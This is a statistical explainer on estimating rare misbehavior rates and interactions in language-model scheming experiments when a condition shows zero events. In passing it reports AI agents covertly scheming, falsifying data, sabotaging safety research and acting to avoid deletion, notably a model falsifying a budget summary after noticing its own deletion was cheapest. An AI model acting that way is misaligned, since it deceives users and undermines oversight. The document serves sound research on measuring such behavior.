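# Estimating misbehavior rates and interactions when an experimental condition produces no misbehavior

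## How zero counts arise in misbehavior experiments

Researchers who study misbehavior in language models usually build a scenario in which a model could do something forbidden, such as leak a document or falsify a figure. They run the scenario many times, count how often the model misbehaves, then change something in the scenario and count again. A rollout is a single run, scored as misbehavior or not. A cell is one combination of settings, with its rollouts and its count of misbehavior events. Current models rarely misbehave in many of these scenarios, so some cells have no events. The observed rate in such a zero cell is 0%, but the model's true rate, the share of misbehavior over an unlimited number of rollouts, may well be higher. Logistic regression, the usual tool for comparing cells, also fails on zero cells because its estimates grow without limit.

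Hopman, Elstner and colleagues ran into this problem in *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (March 2026). They placed AI agents (language models with tools and a task) in four realistic settings where an agent could scheme, meaning covertly take a misaligned action. They divided the possible causes of scheming into agent factors (the model, its system prompt and its tools) and environmental factors (how much the agent stands to lose, whether a user will check its work, and whether its output decides the outcome). They ran 100 rollouts per condition, or 50 in the setting about sabotaging an evaluation, at a sampling temperature of 1.0, so the same prompt could lead to a different run each time.

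In the baseline, environmental incentives were at their highest levels and the prompt had no text encouraging the agent to be goal-directed. Scheming was near zero for every model in every setting except one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview schemed in 3 of 100 rollouts of a budgeting task, where it noticed that its own deletion was the cheapest option and then falsified data in its summary for the user. With 100 rollouts per cell, the smallest observable rate above zero is 1%, so a cell below 3% contains at most two scheming rollouts.

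The agents may have avoided misbehavior because they recognized a test. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Gemini 3 Pro voiced that suspicion in at most 2% of rollouts and the other models never did. But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, which is why Hopman and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The low baseline also made it hard to measure the effects of other factors, so they studied those factors in a prompted variant that schemes far more often.

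Zero counts also arose in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment from the UK AI Security Institute. The first versions of its tests typically produced no misbehavior, so the researchers reworked the scenarios until some appeared. They then collected 628,653 rollouts from 23 models in 11 environments. Even so, 74 of the 253 model-environment pairs (29%) in the published counts contain no misbehavior. GPT-5 produced none in ten of the 11 environments, and Llama 4 Scout produced none in 3,611 rollouts of one environment.

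Each of those pairs pools many different settings, because the study varied twelve factors at once. Multiplying the number of values of each factor gives more than seven million combinations, over ten times the number of rollouts, so hardly any combination can have received more than a few rollouts.

### How often chance alone empties a cell

If each rollout misbehaves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n rollouts contain no misbehavior is (1 − p)^n. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, uses this formula to point out that an observed rate of zero is an estimate of p and does not prove that p is zero.

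If the true misbehavior rate is 1%, a cell with 100 rollouts has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of showing no misbehavior. It has almost the same chance of showing exactly one event, so a single rollout can determine whether a researcher has a zero cell to deal with. An experiment with three on/off factors has eight cells. With 100 rollouts in each and a true rate of 1% in all of them, the chance that none is empty is only 0.63^8, or about 3%.

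| True rate in every cell | One cell of 50 rollouts is empty | One cell of 100 rollouts is empty | At least one of eight cells of 100 is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 97% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 68% |
| 3% | 22% | 5% | 32% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | 5% |

The floor is the range of true rates so close to zero that a sample of the planned size often contains no misbehavior. With 100 rollouts per cell, a true rate of 1% is on the floor and 5% is above it. Between these rates, the chance of getting an empty cell, one with no misbehavior, depends heavily on the number of cells. At a true rate of 3%, a single cell is empty about one time in twenty, but an experiment with eight such cells has at least one empty cell about one time in three.

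The independence assumption matters here. Suppose all the rollouts in a cell share one wording of the scenario, and one wording in ten produces misbehavior 10% of the time while the other nine never produce it. The average rate across wordings is still 1%, but a cell that uses a randomly chosen wording shows no misbehavior about 90% of the time. More rollouts of the same wording would barely change that.

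### Zeros that come from scoring, unfinished runs and tuning

A zero count can depend on how misbehavior is judged as well as on its true rate. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. They varied four factors, including whether the research threatened to replace the model. A language model grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People then read a subset of the flagged runs and judged every one a false positive, mostly because the tested model had given reasonable grounds for a poor choice. The experiment therefore has a few events by the grader's count but no confirmed sabotage.

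Errors of this kind can hide a zero count as well as create one. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of rollouts without misbehavior, 63% of 100-rollout cells with no misbehavior will contain at least one false positive. Missed events are harder to rule out because, as Souly and colleagues point out, a grader is difficult to tune without confirmed cases.

A run can also end before the model faces the choice the experiment tests. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied scenarios where a model must either do something harmful to preserve an assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. Many runs do neither. The researchers therefore split the harmful-action rate into the share of runs that reach a decision, multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. In their simulated agent environments, low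 rates arose mostly because the model seldom reached a decision, not because it decided to refuse.

The evidence comes from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so we don't know how general the pattern is. But the arithmetic applies to any experiment. If only 10 of 100 rollouts reach a decision, a zero count is based on 10 decisions, and a model that chose harm in one decision out of five would still produce a zero count 11% of the time.

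Finally, how researchers adjust their scenarios can affect which cells are empty. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a team that writes a scenario with a threat to the model and sees no misbehavior. The team adjusts the scenario until misbehavior appears, then removes the threat, and the misbehavior drops. Some of that drop would have happened whatever the team removed, because it had tuned the scenario to one exact configuration and any change tends to lower the rate. The empty comparison cell then looks like evidence that the threat mattered. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their own adjustments on randomly chosen factor settings and models.

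Selection can also remove zeros. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, kept a scenario for their benchmark only if at least one model schemed in it during a trial with a long-term goal and a light hint. When they removed the goal, the hint and all other pressure, their agents still schemed in 22% to 32% of rollouts. These rates are far enough from zero to avoid the difficulties discussed here. But they come from scenarios selected because they produced scheming, and the researchers warn against treating them as estimates for deployed systems.

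### Odds, effects and interactions

An invented data set illustrates the statistical problem. The experiment varies two on/off factors, a threat to replace the model and a system prompt instruction to pursue a goal, both of which Järviniemi and colleagues also varied. The four resulting cells follow the layout Ruan and colleagues used for pressure and goals. Each cell has 100 rollouts.

| Cell | Events in 100 rollouts | Odds | Log-odds |
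|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0 | 0 | no finite value |
| Threat of replacement only | 6 | 0.064 | −2.75 |
| Goal instruction only | 3 | 0.031 | −3.48 |
| Both | 20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The rate p is events divided by rollouts, which is 20% in the last cell. The odds are events divided by non-events, or p/(1 − p), so the odds in that cell are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. A rate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and lower rates have negative log-odds.

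An odds ratio compares the odds in two cells. When the goal instruction is present, adding the threat raises the count from 3 to 20 and the odds from 0.031 to 0.25, which is an odds ratio of about 8.1, or an increase of 2.09 in log-odds.

Järviniemi and colleagues give the usual reason for working with odds, which is that a rise from 1% to 5% is a fivefold increase while a rise from 50% to 54% is hardly noticeable, though both are four percentage points. Doubling the odds moves a rate from roughly 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% or 96% to 98%, and these steps are all the same size on the log-odds scale. A rate of zero is not on this scale, because no number of halvings brings the odds to zero.

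Logistic regression is a model that adds up effects on the log-odds scale. For two factors it reads

log-odds = b0 + b1·T + b2·G + b3·T·G

where T is 1 if the threat is present and 0 if not, and G does the same for the goal instruction. The intercept b0 is the log-odds with neither factor. The coefficient b1 is the effect of the threat without the goal instruction, b2 is the effect of the goal instruction without the threat, and b3 is the interaction: the amount by which the effect of one factor changes when the other is switched on.

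Suppose that in another experiment the threat doubles the odds when there is no goal instruction and multiplies them by six when there is one. On the log-odds scale, those effects are 0.69 and 1.79. The interaction is the difference between them, 1.10, which means the second odds ratio is three times the first. The main effect of the threat is its average effect with and without the goal instruction, 1.24, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. Some analyses estimate main effects directly. For instance, *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) codes its factors as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, so that each factor's coefficient reflects an average over the others.

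An interaction of zero means that the threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the same number whether or not there is a goal instruction. Researchers test such claims about models. Jaipersaud and Creager asked whether the importance of a goal and the severity of a harm shift a model's choice independently of each other on the log-odds scale, and found that an additive rule explained over half of the variation in cases not used to fit it. They avoided zero counts because they read the probabilities of the two possible answers directly from the model instead of counting rollouts.

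The size of an interaction, and sometimes its existence, depends on the scale. In the invented data, the threat raises the misbehavior rate by 6 percentage points without the goal instruction (from 0% to 6%) and by 17 points with it (from 3% to 20%), so the interaction is 11 points. On the log-odds scale, the threat's effect is 2.09 with the goal instruction but has no finite value without it, because the starting odds are zero. The condition with neither factor enters all four regression coefficients, so none of them has a finite estimate. The effect of each factor when the other is present is still finite, with an odds ratio of 8.1 for the threat and 3.9 for the goal instruction.

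A near-zero count arose in one environment of Järviniemi and colleagues, where an assistant had to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it unless their goal conflicted with the humans' goal. Partly as a result, the overall effect of goal conflict for those models was too large to fit on the published graph. Its true size depends on how rare the failure is without a conflict, which is hard to estimate precisely from a near-zero count.

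In the invented data, one of the four cells has no events in 100 rollouts. This raises two questions: what the true rate in that cell could be, and what we can conclude about the effects of the threat and the goal instruction, and about their interaction, when these depend on all four cells.

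## What zero events in one condition say about its true rate

In the invented experiment, the cell with neither factor had no misbehavior in 100 rollouts. Researchers usually put an error bar on an observed rate with the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of it:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of rollouts. When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even with only three rollouts.

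The bootstrap has the same problem. It draws many new samples from the observed rollouts, with replacement, and measures uncertainty by the spread of their rates. But samples drawn from 100 zeros contain only zeros, so their rates have no spread. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both kinds of interval shrinking to zero width on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition.

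A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments, and the percentage that it actually achieves is its coverage. If the true rate is 1%, about 37% of cells with 100 rollouts have no events, and the Wald interval misses the true rate in all of them. The interval includes 1% in cells with one to five events, and cells with more events are very rare, so the coverage is about 63%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage is 39%.

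The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. One hundred rollouts are too few for this approximation when the true rate is 1%, because they contain only one event on average and the distribution of the count is far from symmetrical.

### The exact upper limit and the rule of three

A better interval starts from the chance of an empty cell, (1 − p)^n. With 100 rollouts, an empty cell is strong evidence against a true rate of 5%, which would very rarely produce one, and hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.5%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which an empty cell has a chance of exactly 5%:

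(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 rollouts this is 2.95%, or about 3.0%.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) cites two papers from the early 1980s for it. It is always higher than the exact limit, but not by much unless the sample is tiny. For 50 rollouts it gives 6%, compared with an exact limit of 5.8%, and for ten rollouts it gives 30%, compared with 26%.

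Doctors have long used the rule for harms they have not yet observed. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a zero complication rate in more than 30 patients. The rule applies to a researcher who has seen no misbehavior in 100 rollouts just as it does to a surgeon who has seen no complications in 100 operations.

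The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any count. It is an exact method, meaning it uses the binomial distribution of the count rather than a large-sample approximation. The 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When none of n rollouts shows misbehavior, the lower end is 0% and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 3.6% for 100 rollouts.

The difference between 3.0% and 3.6% comes only from how the 5% chance of error is divided between the two ends of the interval. A researcher who only wants to know how high the rate could be can put all 5% at the upper end and report 3.0%. One who wants intervals for all four cells should use the two-sided version throughout. Researchers should choose before seeing the counts, because switching to the one-sided limit whenever a cell has no events raises the chance of error above 5%.

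In the invented data, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0% to 3.6% with neither factor, 0.6% to 8.5% with the goal instruction only, 2.2% to 12.6% with the threat only, and 12.7% to 29.2% with both. The interval for the condition with neither factor, which produced no misbehavior, overlaps with those of both single-factor conditions, so its true rate could be as high as theirs.

### Wilson and Bayesian limits

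The Wilson interval repairs the Wald interval with one change. The Wald formula calculates the standard error at the observed rate, which is where the trouble starts. Wilson's method calculates it at each candidate rate p, and keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. For an empty cell, the upper limit is the rate that satisfies

p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

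Squaring both sides and solving for p gives 3.84/(n + 3.84), since 1.96² is 3.84. For 100 rollouts this is 3.7%.

Bayesian intervals need a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the experiment. For a single rate, the convenient choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). After r events in n rollouts, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The prior therefore works as if the researcher had already seen a events and b non-events.

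The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n rollouts with no misbehavior, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds p is (1 − p)^(n+1), which equals the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n + 1 rollouts if the true rate is p. The upper end of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/(n+1)), or 3.6% for 100 rollouts, almost the same as the Clopper-Pearson limit.

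Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. (In logistic regression it becomes the penalty in Firth's method.) After zero events in n rollouts, the posterior is Beta(0.5, n + 0.5). Its upper limit has no simple formula, but any statistics package can calculate it. For 100 rollouts, it is 2.5%.

| Method | Upper limit after zero events | 0 of 50 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
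| Wald | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 1 − 0.025^(1/n) | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Wilson | 3.84/(n + 3.84) | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| Uniform prior | 1 − 0.025^(1/(n+1)) | 7.0% | 3.6% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 97.5% point of Beta(0.5, n + 0.5) | 4.9% | 2.5% |

The Clopper-Pearson limit and the limit from the uniform prior are both about 3.6%, but they mean different things. The Clopper-Pearson limit means that if the true rate were above 3.6%, a cell of 100 would show no misbehavior less than 2.5% of the time. The limit from the uniform prior means that, given that prior, the true rate itself has a 97.5% probability of being below 3.6%.

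All of these limits also depend on the scores being correct, and a language model judge can easily have an error rate above 3%.

### Guaranteed coverage or coverage that is right on average

Clopper-Pearson intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Because event counts are whole numbers, no interval method can have exactly 95% coverage at every rate, so a method that never falls below 95% must usually exceed it. Many statisticians think this makes the intervals needlessly wide, and would accept coverage slightly below 95% at some rates and slightly above it at others, as long as it averages about 95%.

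Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two events and two non-events to the data before applying the Wald formula. For 0 events in 100, its upper limit is 4.4%. They also found that the Wald interval's coverage varies erratically as the rate or sample size changes, and that the textbook rules for when it is safe to use are unreliable.

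*Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), a follow-up by the same three statisticians, compared the average lengths of the intervals. Agresti-Coull was the longest of the alternatives to Wald, and the others were shorter than Wald except when the true rate was near 0 or 1. Conditions with zero events occur in that range, where the Wald interval is short partly because it often has zero width.

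Two recent simulation studies tested these intervals for evaluations of language models. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and checked how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which both came close to their stated coverage even in small samples.

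A Wald interval that covers the true rate 92.5% of the time on average does much worse at the floor. When every rate is equally likely, only about 1% of samples of size 100 have no successes, so empty cells hardly affect the average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other sets of rates, including one centered near 17% and fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. A success rate of 95% is equivalent to a misbehavior rate of 5%, which is above the floor for 100 rollouts. With ten questions, a model that is right 95% of the time gets a perfect score 60% of the time, so the smallest samples do test something like the floor. But none of the fixed rates represents a misbehavior rate of 1%.

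In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested pass rates closer to 0% and 100%. To choose default methods for evalstats, a software package for analyzing AI evaluations, he simulated twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98% at sample sizes up to 100, repeating each combination 2,000 times. He reported both the average coverage and the worst coverage for any single combination.

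| 95% interval | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 points |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 points |

The bootstrap did about as badly as Wald, with the same worst case. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, treating the score on the whole benchmark as the true value. Wald did better on these samples, with 90.6% coverage, compared with 95.8% for Wilson and 97.5% for Clopper-Pearson. The package uses Wilson by default. Arawjo considered Jeffreys about equally good but preferred to avoid a Bayesian method for consistency.

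These simulations do reach the floor in small samples. A true rate of 2% leaves a sample of 30 empty 55% of the time. It leaves a sample of 100 empty only 13% of the time, though, and Arawjo did not simulate lower rates. For a misbehavior experiment with 100 rollouts per cell, the most relevant rates are thus missing from both studies. No simulation is necessary to fill the gap, because the binomial distribution gives the coverage directly:

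| 95% interval, 100 rollouts | True rate 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 39% | 63% | 87% | 80% | 88% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Wilson | 91% | 92% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Uniform prior | 91% | 92% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 99% | 98% | 98% | 92% | 93% |

Coverage in the Wald row rises, falls and rises again, which is the erratic behavior that Brown and colleagues described. The Wilson interval's coverage falls short at the lowest rates because the interval can miss the true rate when a few events occur, not when the cell is empty. With a true rate of 1% and three events, for example, the interval starts at 1.03%, just above the true rate. An empty cell gives an interval from 0% to 3.7%.

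Jeffreys' interval has the opposite weakness: it can exclude the true rate too often. A model with a true rate of 3% shows no misbehavior in about 5% of experiments, and the interval then stops at 2.5%, below the true rate. If the true rate is just above the interval's upper limit, this happens in 8% of experiments, but a two-sided 95% interval should miss at that end in only 2.5%.

So the dispute hardly affects the upper bound on an empty cell's true rate. For 100 rollouts, the bounds from Clopper-Pearson, Wilson and the uniform prior agree to within about 0.1 percentage points, and Clopper-Pearson also guarantees at least its stated coverage. The argument for the narrower intervals is stronger for cells with some events and for comparisons of many models, where extra width makes real differences harder to see.

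### What the prior contributes

Bowyer and colleagues chose the uniform prior so that the data alone would determine the error bars. They warn that a more informative prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. Winkler and colleagues argue that no prior can be neutral when there are no events. Statisticians commonly call both the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior "noninformative", but for the same zero-event condition, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 3.6% and Jeffreys' prior gives 2.5%.

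A new contrast agent for X-ray imaging caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the true rate. Under symmetrical priors Beta(a, a) with a between 0 and 1, the 95% upper limit ranges from almost zero to the same 1.8%, depending on a. Before any data, each of these priors gives a 50% probability that more than half of all patients would have a serious reaction, which no doctor would have believed.

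Winkler and colleagues based their prior on the previous agent, which had caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The prior had that average and gave a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. After none of the 167 patients had a reaction, the upper limit was 0.11%, about one sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. When they varied the strength of the prior but kept its average at 0.15%, the limit never exceeded 0.4%.

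But most of that improvement comes from the prior rather than from the 167 patients, so it depends on the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. A researcher who tests a new model in a newly written scenario seldom has a record comparable to years of hospital use. An earlier model's misbehavior rate might serve as the prior, but researchers may be running the experiment because people suspect that the new model is different.

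Winkler and colleagues also object to reporting only an upper limit for the sake of caution, because overestimating a false positive rate can lead to underestimating a danger. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false positive rate gave only about a 2% probability that she had the disorder, while using a rate of zero gave 100%. Their own estimate of that probability, which used the average of a posterior distribution, was about 5%.

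The same thing can happen when a condition with no events is the baseline of a comparison. In the invented data, the threat alone produced 6 events in 100 rollouts. If the true rate without the threat is at its upper limit of 3.6%, the threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by only 1.7. If the true rate is 0.1%, it multiplies them by 64. The upper limit is a cautious estimate of misbehavior without the threat, but using it as the baseline gives a low estimate of the threat's effect.

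A rate of zero has no finite value on the log-odds scale, so the same interval there has an upper end of −3.28 and no lower end.

### Rollouts that share a scenario

All the limits so far assume 100 independent rollouts. Many researchers instead write, say, ten scenarios and run each ten times. Since some scenarios elicit misbehavior more often than others, a second run of one scenario adds less information than the first run of a new one.

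The loss is straightforward to calculate. Suppose each scenario has m rollouts, and let ρ be the correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario. A single rollout, scored 0 or 1, has variance p(1 − p). The number of events in one scenario would have variance m × p(1 − p) if its rollouts were independent. Correlation adds ρ × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of rollouts, so the total is

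m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the overall rate. Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rollouts that would be equally informative.

With ten rollouts of each of ten scenarios and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample is 27 rollouts, and the one-sided upper limit rises from 3.0% to 10.5%.

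| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Effective sample out of 100 | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 27 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.75 | 13 | 21% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

When ρ is 1, each scenario has the same outcome on every run, so the experiment is equivalent to ten rollouts. Running the same scenarios more times helps little even at moderate correlations. With ρ = 0.3, running each of the ten scenarios 100 times instead of ten lowers the limit only from 10.5% to 8.8%.

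These limits are approximate. The design effect gives the correct variance, but the chance of observing no misbehavior depends on how the rates are distributed across scenarios. Bowyer and colleagues model each scenario's rate as a draw from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.3 and no misbehavior in ten scenarios, their model gives an upper limit of 6.8%. If the tested model instead misbehaves 37% of the time in about a quarter of all scenarios and never in the rest, ρ is still 0.3 but the limit is 9.6%. The design-effect formula gives a limit that is somewhat too high in both cases, but much closer than the 3.0% obtained by ignoring clustering.

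The correction is needed for claims about scenarios of this kind in general, of which the ten in the experiment are a sample. If the claim concerns only those ten, 3.0% is still a valid upper limit on their average rate. Repeated runs of one fixed scenario are independent, and for a given average rate, zero events are most likely when all ten scenarios have the same rate. Unequal rates can therefore only make the limit more conservative.

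We can't estimate ρ from a condition with no events, because any correlation is compatible with a hundred zeros if the overall rate is low enough. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction for clustering, don't help. They sum the products of deviations from the mean within each scenario, so when every score is zero, the standard error is zero too. In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that these standard errors gave poor coverage in small samples even when the scores varied. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached nominal coverage.

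That Bayesian model returns a sensible-looking interval for an empty cell, but it needs a prior for the clustering. The prior in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations has a median of 0.59 for ρ. When there are no events, that assumption strongly affects the upper limit.

A researcher can take an estimate of ρ from other studies. Arawjo measured how consistently six models answered the same questions over five runs of nine benchmarks and found a median correlation of about 0.75, which would put the limit at 21%. But the benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, where a model often gets a given question right every time or wrong every time. The correlation for rare misbehavior is probably lower, because ρ can't be larger than the highest rate in any scenario. If ρ were 0.75, the model would have to misbehave at least three times out of four in some scenarios of this kind.

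The other cells of the same experiment are a closer source for estimating ρ. In the invented data, the cell with both factors had 20 events. If all 20 came from two of the ten scenarios, with the model misbehaving in every rollout of those two, ρ in that cell would be 1. If each scenario had produced two events, there would be no sign of clustering. Adding a threat can change which scenarios lead a model to misbehave, so ρ may be different in the cell with no events. It is safest to report the upper limit for several values of ρ, along with the number of scenarios and the number of rollouts per scenario.

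## Why a zero cell makes logistic regression estimates infinite

Most software fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the coefficients that give the observed counts the highest probability (the likelihood). When a cell has a count of zero, this search may have no finite solution.

Take the 100 rollouts with neither factor on their own, and let η be the log-odds of misbehavior in that cell, so that p = e^η/(1 + e^η). For r events in n rollouts, the logarithm of the likelihood changes with η at the rate

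r − n × p

If the cell has both events and non-events, this slope is zero at p = r/n, where the likelihood peaks. If r is zero, the slope is −n × p, which is negative at every finite η, so lowering the log-odds always makes the data more probable.

| Log-odds | Misbehavior rate | Likelihood of 0 events in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 16% |
| −5 | 0.67% | 51% |
| −6 | 0.25% | 78% |
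| −8 | 0.03% | 97% |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | 99.99998% |

The likelihood keeps rising toward 100% but never reaches it, so no finite value maximizes it. Statisticians say that the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, or that it is minus infinity. Most of the rise is over by −8, though. Between −8 and −20 the rate falls by a factor of about 160,000 but the likelihood gains only three percentage points, so 100 rollouts are hardly enough to distinguish −8 from −20.

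### Which coefficients become infinite

With the interaction in the model, the four coefficients reproduce the four observed rates exactly. Writing L for the log-odds in each cell, they are

b0 = L(neither)

b1 = L(threat) − L(neither)

b2 = L(goal) − L(neither)

b3 = L(both) − L(threat) − L(goal) + L(neither)

In the invented data, L(neither) is −∞, so the intercept b0 and the interaction are −∞, and the effects of the threat and the goal instruction are both +∞.

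The interaction is negative only because of which cell is empty. It would still be −∞ if the single-factor cells had one event each and the joint cell had 99. Taken literally, the negative sign means that the threat has a much larger effect without the goal instruction than with it. On the scale of rates, however, the interaction in the invented data is positive, at 11 percentage points.

If one rollout in the empty cell had shown misbehavior, the estimated interaction would be finite, at +0.25, with a 95% Wald interval from −2.2 to 2.7. That interval is too wide to determine even the sign of the interaction, but it accurately reflects how little we can learn about it from this experiment.

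The infinities move if a different cell is empty:

| Empty cell | Intercept | Threat | Goal instruction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | −∞ | +∞ | +∞ | −∞ |
| Threat only | finite | −∞ | finite | +∞ |
| Goal instruction only | finite | finite | −∞ | +∞ |
| Both | finite | finite | finite | −∞ |

The interaction estimate is infinite in every row because it depends on all four cells. Whether the estimates in the other columns are infinite depends on how the researcher codes the factors. With −1 and +1 coding, every coefficient depends on all four cells, so one cell with no misbehavior makes them all infinite.

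Changing how the factors are coded can also help. Suppose the researcher uses the cell with both factors as the baseline and measures the effect of removing each one. The intercept is then −1.39, removing the threat changes the log-odds by −2.09, and removing the goal instruction changes them by −1.37. Only the interaction is still infinite. The fitted rates stay the same, but the output now includes a usable interval for the threat's effect when the goal instruction is present. The odds ratio is 8.1, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 28.

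### Separation and overlap

*On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) shows when a logistic regression has finite estimates by sorting data sets into three cases. The test for which case applies gives each coefficient a weight and, for each rollout, adds up the weights of the terms that are switched on. The intercept is always on, and the interaction is on only when both factors are.

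In complete separation, some choice of weights gives every rollout with misbehavior a positive total and every rollout without it a negative total. In quasi-complete separation, no weights do that, but some give every rollout with misbehavior a total of zero or more and every other rollout a total of zero or less, with at least one total that is not zero. Otherwise, the data overlap. Albert and Anderson proved that all the estimates are finite if the data overlap, and that at least one is infinite otherwise.

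Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026), in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give a short proof. Moving the coefficients in the direction of separating weights makes at least one observed outcome more probable and none less probable. This improves the fit from any finite starting point, so no finite point is the best. When the data overlap, moving the coefficients ever further in any direction drives the probability of some observed outcome toward zero. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the observed outcomes, so it also falls toward zero, and its peak must be at a finite point. The proof also covers models for ordered categories, so it applies if a judge rates misbehavior on a severity scale.

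For the invented data, weights of −1 on the intercept, +1 on threat, +1 on goal instruction and −1 on their interaction give each of the 100 rollouts in the zero cell a total of −1. All other rollouts, including the 29 with misbehavior, have a total of zero. This is quasi-complete separation, and the infinite coefficients have the same signs as the weights.

A zero cell usually produces quasi-complete separation, because other cells contain both events and non-events. Complete separation requires a more extreme result, such as 0 of 100 without the threat and 100 of 100 with it. The definitions refer to individual rollouts, so a researcher who treated each cell as one data point, labeled by whether it contained any events, would wrongly conclude that the invented data are completely separated.

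### The same data without the interaction

Without the interaction term, the same counts give finite estimates. Separation would require totals of zero in all three cells with mixed outcomes. Because the model has only three weights, this forces every weight to be zero, so the data overlap.

Maximum likelihood makes the fitted number of events equal the observed number for the whole experiment, for all rollouts with the threat, and for all rollouts with the goal instruction. If the fitted number in the empty cell is x, the others must be 6 − x for the threat, 3 − x for the goal instruction and 20 + x for both. With no interaction, the threat's odds ratio is the same at both settings of the goal instruction, which gives

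[x/(100 − x)] × [(20 + x)/(80 − x)] = [(6 − x)/(94 + x)] × [(3 − x)/(97 + x)]

The solution is x ≈ 0.55, so the fitted misbehavior rate with neither factor is about 0.55%. In this fit, the threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 10.3 and the goal instruction multiplies them by 4.5. A cell with a 0.55% rate would show no misbehavior 57% of the time, so the observed zero is unsurprising under this model.

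But the finite baseline comes mostly from extrapolating from the other three cells, assuming that the two factors have independent effects on the log-odds. Because the model assumes this, its fit cannot be used as evidence about whether the factors interact.

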